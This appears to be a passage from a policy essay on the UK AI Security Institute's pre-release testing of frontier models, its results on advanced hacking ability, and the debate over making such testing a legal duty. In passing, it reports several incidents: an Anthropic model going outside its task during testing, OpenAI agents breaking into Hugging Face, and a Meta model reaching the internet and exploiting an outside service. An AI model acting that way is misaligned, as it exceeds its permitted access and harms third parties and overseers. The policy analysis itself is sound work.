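The evidence is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version for four days with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). It ran the model on Zero Energy, its most difficult simulated company network, which had taken five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no weak route in for the model to find. The National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design.

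GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete wrote.

Four days would once have been enough only for AISI's lightest tests. This time they were enough for its hardest hacking test, partly because the model was so fast. At GPT-6 Astra's speed, a single typical run would have taken nearly two days. The result was also easy to interpret, because the model succeeded in all 12 attempts and AISI did not need another month to establish that the model could do the task.

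When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it rated the model "Critical", its term for a very high level of hacking ability. AISI said its results supported the rating, but it published them on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. Until then, customers again had to rely on the developer's account.

OpenAI had also given AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before the October reversal, so this test does not show that the reversal made a difference. Anthropic's next model is better evidence. The company launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one model with two sets of safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) published *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card with a section on "UK AISI Testing". AISI almost certainly had the model before 9 November, less than a month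 after the reported reversal, because its results appeared in the launch documents. The section is among the tests of alignment, which concern how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm, so AISI may not have tested the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic and AISI had already been working together again on an older model, Mythos 5. On 23 October they published separate investigations of what it had done during the July incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined all nine runs in which the model had gone outside its task. This work was useful, but it did not depend on the White House changing its position, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 months earlier.

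No one seems to have publicly confirmed that AISI has tested a new model from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI since October. It may have done so without an announcement, since British ministers still do not name the models that AISI can see, and a developer may prefer to keep a test private. AISI has so far published results on the hardest hacking test only for OpenAI's models. It said in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expected to test models from other developers, but it did not say which ones or whether they had agreed.

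## British proposals to make testing a legal duty

British testers regained early access in October 2026 without any new rule, and a company or a foreign government could withdraw it again. In 2024, before taking office, Labour had promised binding rules for AI developers. By early December 2026 ministers had still not introduced a bill, and the business secretary was arguing against one.

### From a manifesto pledge to no bill

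Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Such regulation could include compulsory testing, but it could also mean rules on security or reporting accidents.

In government, ministers tied the promise to AISI. Hersey wrote in November 2024 that the promised legislation would underpin the institute's powers, and in January 2025 the government told MPs that it would put AISI on a statutory footing, meaning a basis in an act of parliament. Such an act could make AISI permanent and protect its independence without requiring anything of developers, or it could give AISI a right to demand unreleased models. Ministers seem never to have published a draft showing which they meant.

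In the summer of 2025 an MP asked whether the government would make testing before release mandatory. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, replied on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to deliver on the manifesto, according to Parallel Parliament. She gave no date and did not say whether the law would cover testing. Kanishka Narayan answered a similar question that October by describing AISI's "voluntary collaboration" with developers. He did not mention legislation, though a short written answer can omit things for many reasons. In April 2026 he told another MP that, for the "vast majority" of AI systems, rules should apply where people use them, Parallel Parliament records. Under that approach, a regulator checks how a bank or a hospital uses AI, rather than checking the underlying model. His wording still left room for a law on the few most powerful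 models.

Narayan explained his thinking much more fully on 8 July 2026, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over models. Narayan said that legislation mattered less than making Britain about the best place in the world at checking models before release. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had early access because of a statute. He said Britain was the only country besides the United States that got closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It had achieved this by building a capable institute, so he wanted to know why it should switch methods. He was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point.

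This was a reasonable defence of a working arrangement, but the arrangement depended on the companies and their government wanting it to continue. Narayan himself called Britain's ability to get the models "very tenuous". Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test.

Pressure for a law grew over the autumn. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, sent Narayan the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ten days later the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), though they were mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade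 Committee, a renamed version of the one that had questioned Narayan, made the most direct challenge on 18 November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their release.

In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government, by then led by Andy Burnham, as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a legal step could lose Britain its access to frontier models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times reported him as saying that a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive.

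There is no bill to examine. Heaton (2026), in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*, noted in September that the government had said since 2024 that it intended to legislate but had not introduced a bill. In November, the committee still found no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Ministers have introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the committee plans to compare its protections with the evidence it hears on safety testing. According to Parallel Parliament, a peer complained in June that the government was legislating on cybersecurity while hesitating over a comparable approach to AI safety.

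### What "core frontier models" leaves out

Narayan's case against changing the system depended on how much early access to models AISI already had. When he described that access in July, Maynard asked whether it covered all the models or only some. Narayan did not know about the first generation, but said that among recent models AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" from the three companies.

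He did not define "core". He may have meant each company's most capable general-purpose models. That would fit AISI's practice, since it wrote in October 2024 that it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available. It makes sense for a small institute to skip minor updates and cheaper versions, which are less likely to do anything new, but these may have weaker safeguards or far more users.

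The larger problem is that a minister can decide afterwards which models were core. If AISI misses a model, the minister can call it a variant or an experiment. The word "recent" is just as flexible. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most advanced model in March 2025, and AISI received it only after the public did. Narayan's claim therefore holds only if that launch was no longer recent or did not count as a release. A list of models with dates would settle this, but ministers do not publish one.

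Maynard also doubted how thorough the tests were. He said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a "compressed testing window". He had weakened his case by first claiming, wrongly, that AISI was not testing any of these models. Narayan replied that the results were in the companies' launch documents, and offered to send the committee more detail. That does not really answer Maynard, because the published results could still come from tests that were too short.

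Narayan did not name Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, among other companies listed at Bletchley Park. Microsoft has had a research partnership with AISI since May 2026, but there is no public evidence that it has supplied an unreleased model. Meta's models are capable enough to matter. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had reached the internet because of a faulty test set-up at a security firm and exploited a weakness in an outside service.

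xAI had already come up in the Commons. On 20 May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's analysis before release had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, Westminster Brief records. She raised the case for mandatory vetting. Her example does not show that AISI's tests failed, because nobody has confirmed that AISI had Grok before its release. In January Narayan had declined to say whether xAI gave such access. If it did not, a legal duty would at least have put the model in front of testers, although they would also have needed to look for that particular harm.

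Narayan's claim also left out open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does test some of them once they are public, and its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. *Updates on AISI's work* also shows that open models' lag on hacking had shrunk to four to seven months by July 2026, from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the lag keeps shrinking, early access to closed models from three American-owned companies will cover less and less of the danger.

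### What a law would have to define

A bill would have to settle the questions that governments and companies left open at Bletchley Park, and experience since then has made some of them harder.

A law would have to define which models must be tested. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with less. A threshold based on ability would require testing a model to find out whether the law covers it. Parliament could instead name the companies, as the manifesto's "handful" implies, and let a minister add others by regulation.

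An act would have to cover both the public version of a model and one with its safeguards off. eWeek pointed out that it would also have to say whether it covered only the base model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. AISI's testers saw why this matters in the July accident, when agents could act against real people only because they had internet access. A developer cannot predict every tool that customers will connect, but the law could reasonably require it to give testers the tools it sells with the model and let them add others.

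**What counts as release.** An act should refer to public access and avoid a word like "deployment", as Google's experimental launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. A public-access test would still miss models that a company uses internally for months before selling them. The November committee treated controls on such use as a separate gap, and AISI wrote in October that some risks were now emerging during development.

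The EU's code of practice suggests a minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations. If an act had required developers to give AISI a model that long before its release in Britain, AISI would have received Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026, on 3 August. That was six days after the accident that led AISI to pause its riskiest hacking tests until about 1 October.

If the act let Anthropic launch after the 20 days, the company would have obeyed the law even though AISI had not finished the most important tests. If the act made it wait for AISI to finish, British customers might have waited until October or later for a product that Americans could buy on 1 September. The act would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, because Anthropic did not offer it to anyone in Britain.

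AISI's capacity would be a problem even without an accident. Anthropic launched new models again on 22 September and 9 November. At 20 working days per launch, AISI would have had an unreleased Anthropic model for most of the period from early August to early November. A workable law would probably have to allow shorter tests for updates and let AISI rely on another approved tester when it could not do the work itself.

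An act could require developers to provide their own test results and an explanation of their safeguards, which AISI already asks for. A law that also demanded details of how companies train their models would meet much stronger resistance. Narayan told MPs that AISI passes what it learns to national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. An act could list who may see the findings and punish leaks, which would give developers some protection in return for disclosing their secrets. It could also require AISI to publish a short account after a model's launch, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

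The November committee listed access to models and the power to stop them as separate gaps, and Parliament could grant one without the other. With a right of access alone, AISI could warn ministers about a bad result, but the developer could still launch the model. When Maynard put it to Narayan that Britain could not stop a release, Narayan answered, "We cannot stop those models." A power to delay releases would change that, but somebody would first have to decide how much risk is too much, and the committee found that Britain has no definition of acceptable harm. A minister who blocked a product because of one score would struggle to defend the decision in court, since scores can change sharply with the set-up of a test, as they did in the American tests of 2024. A short delay while AISI and the developer repeated the test would be easier to justify.

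### Would a duty secure access?

The main argument for a legal duty is that voluntary cooperation has already failed, and companies were not always at fault. The November committee wrote that the voluntary arrangement does not guarantee access before release, or action when official and company assessments differ. The arrangement also favours companies that stay away, because those that cooperate spend staff time on AISI's tests and risk bad results before a launch. The most the MPs could propose in 2024 was to name developers who refused, whereas a duty would apply to all developers.

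A legal duty might also help a company that wanted to cooperate. In September 2026 the White House could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from AISI knowing that neither would break British law by agreeing. With a duty in force, the companies could have answered that they were legally required to hand the models over if they wanted to sell them in Britain. That would be a good answer to an informal request but a much weaker one to a formal order like the export controls of June 2026, because a company that cannot obey both governments will almost certainly obey its own. The company could avoid breaking either law by not releasing the model in Britain.

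Reynolds is worried about this outcome. He said that having rules but no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. British businesses and the public could lose the products or get them late. AISI could also lose its early access, which officials fear would happen if a new regulator were created, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Constantin.

Neither fear is silly, but no developer seems to have said publicly that it would leave Britain over a duty to share models for testing. Developers already give AISI models voluntarily, so a modest duty would add little burden for those that cooperate now. A power to block releases would be a heavier burden. Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, presumably meaning that a British law would not work alone. Parliament plainly could pass one, and Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the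 business committee, argues that it can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

He is right about part of the problem. The November committee acknowledged that most developers of the leading models are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A ban on sales gives Britain some power over a company that wants British customers, but almost none over a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights online, where anyone in Britain can download them. Even Google DeepMind may be less subject to British law than it appears. Narayan told MPs that none of the three companies was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". That is an odd description of a laboratory with its headquarters in London, and Parliament could at least impose duties on the people and offices there.

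A duty could also make cooperation worse in ways that are hard to see from outside. Anthropic gave AISI at least two snapshots of Mythos Preview before its launch, and developers' engineers have explained their safeguards to AISI staff. No act could list every useful form of help like this. Under a duty, a company that now answers questions freely might send them to its lawyers, especially if the answers could delay a launch. Drafting the duty as a minimum would help, since companies could still give more, but some would probably stop at the minimum.

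If Britain cannot legislate for fear of losing access to the models, it has to accept whatever access foreign companies and their governments offer, which ministers may not want. The fear will grow as the models become more useful. Ministers could reduce that dependence by acting with other countries, because a company could leave one medium-sized market more easily than a dozen. The November committee called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants Britain to pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

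### Standards, and relying less on early access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is not asking for a legal duty. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, a day after the Telegraph reported that AISI's access was back, the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort on best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. The work followed Burnham's commitment at the United Nations in September to develop principles and standards for the most capable systems.

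The statement is weak evidence that AISI's staff think a duty would be a mistake. AISI needs developers' goodwill, so it would be unwise to threaten them, and ministers and Parliament decide whether to legislate. Agreed standards could make a law easier to draft, because it could require developers to meet those standards rather than simply to be safe. But while standards are voluntary, developers can ignore them as easily as they can ignore voluntary tests.

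Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose that AISI should depend less on seeing models early. They argue that the institute can no longer take this for granted after losing access for 17 days. They want it to help build a British industry of private testers, with Inspect, its free testing software, as a common tool. AISI could help set requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify those firms. They also want AISI to do more research on subjects such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do.

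Much of this would be useful whatever happens to early access, and the White House could not easily stop it. But it would not replace testing before release, because someone would still have to find vulnerabilities before customers or attackers did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves credit AISI's early evaluations with finding dozens of them. Private testers, like AISI, need developers' permission.

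Parliament could also pass a much smaller law requiring any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to state at launch whether AISI had tested it, which version AISI had and for how many days. This would cost a developer almost nothing and reveal no secrets about an unreleased product. A company under instructions from Washington could comply by reporting that AISI had not tested the model. The law would give AISI no new right of access, but MPs could see what testing each company had reported without having to ask a minister what "core" means.
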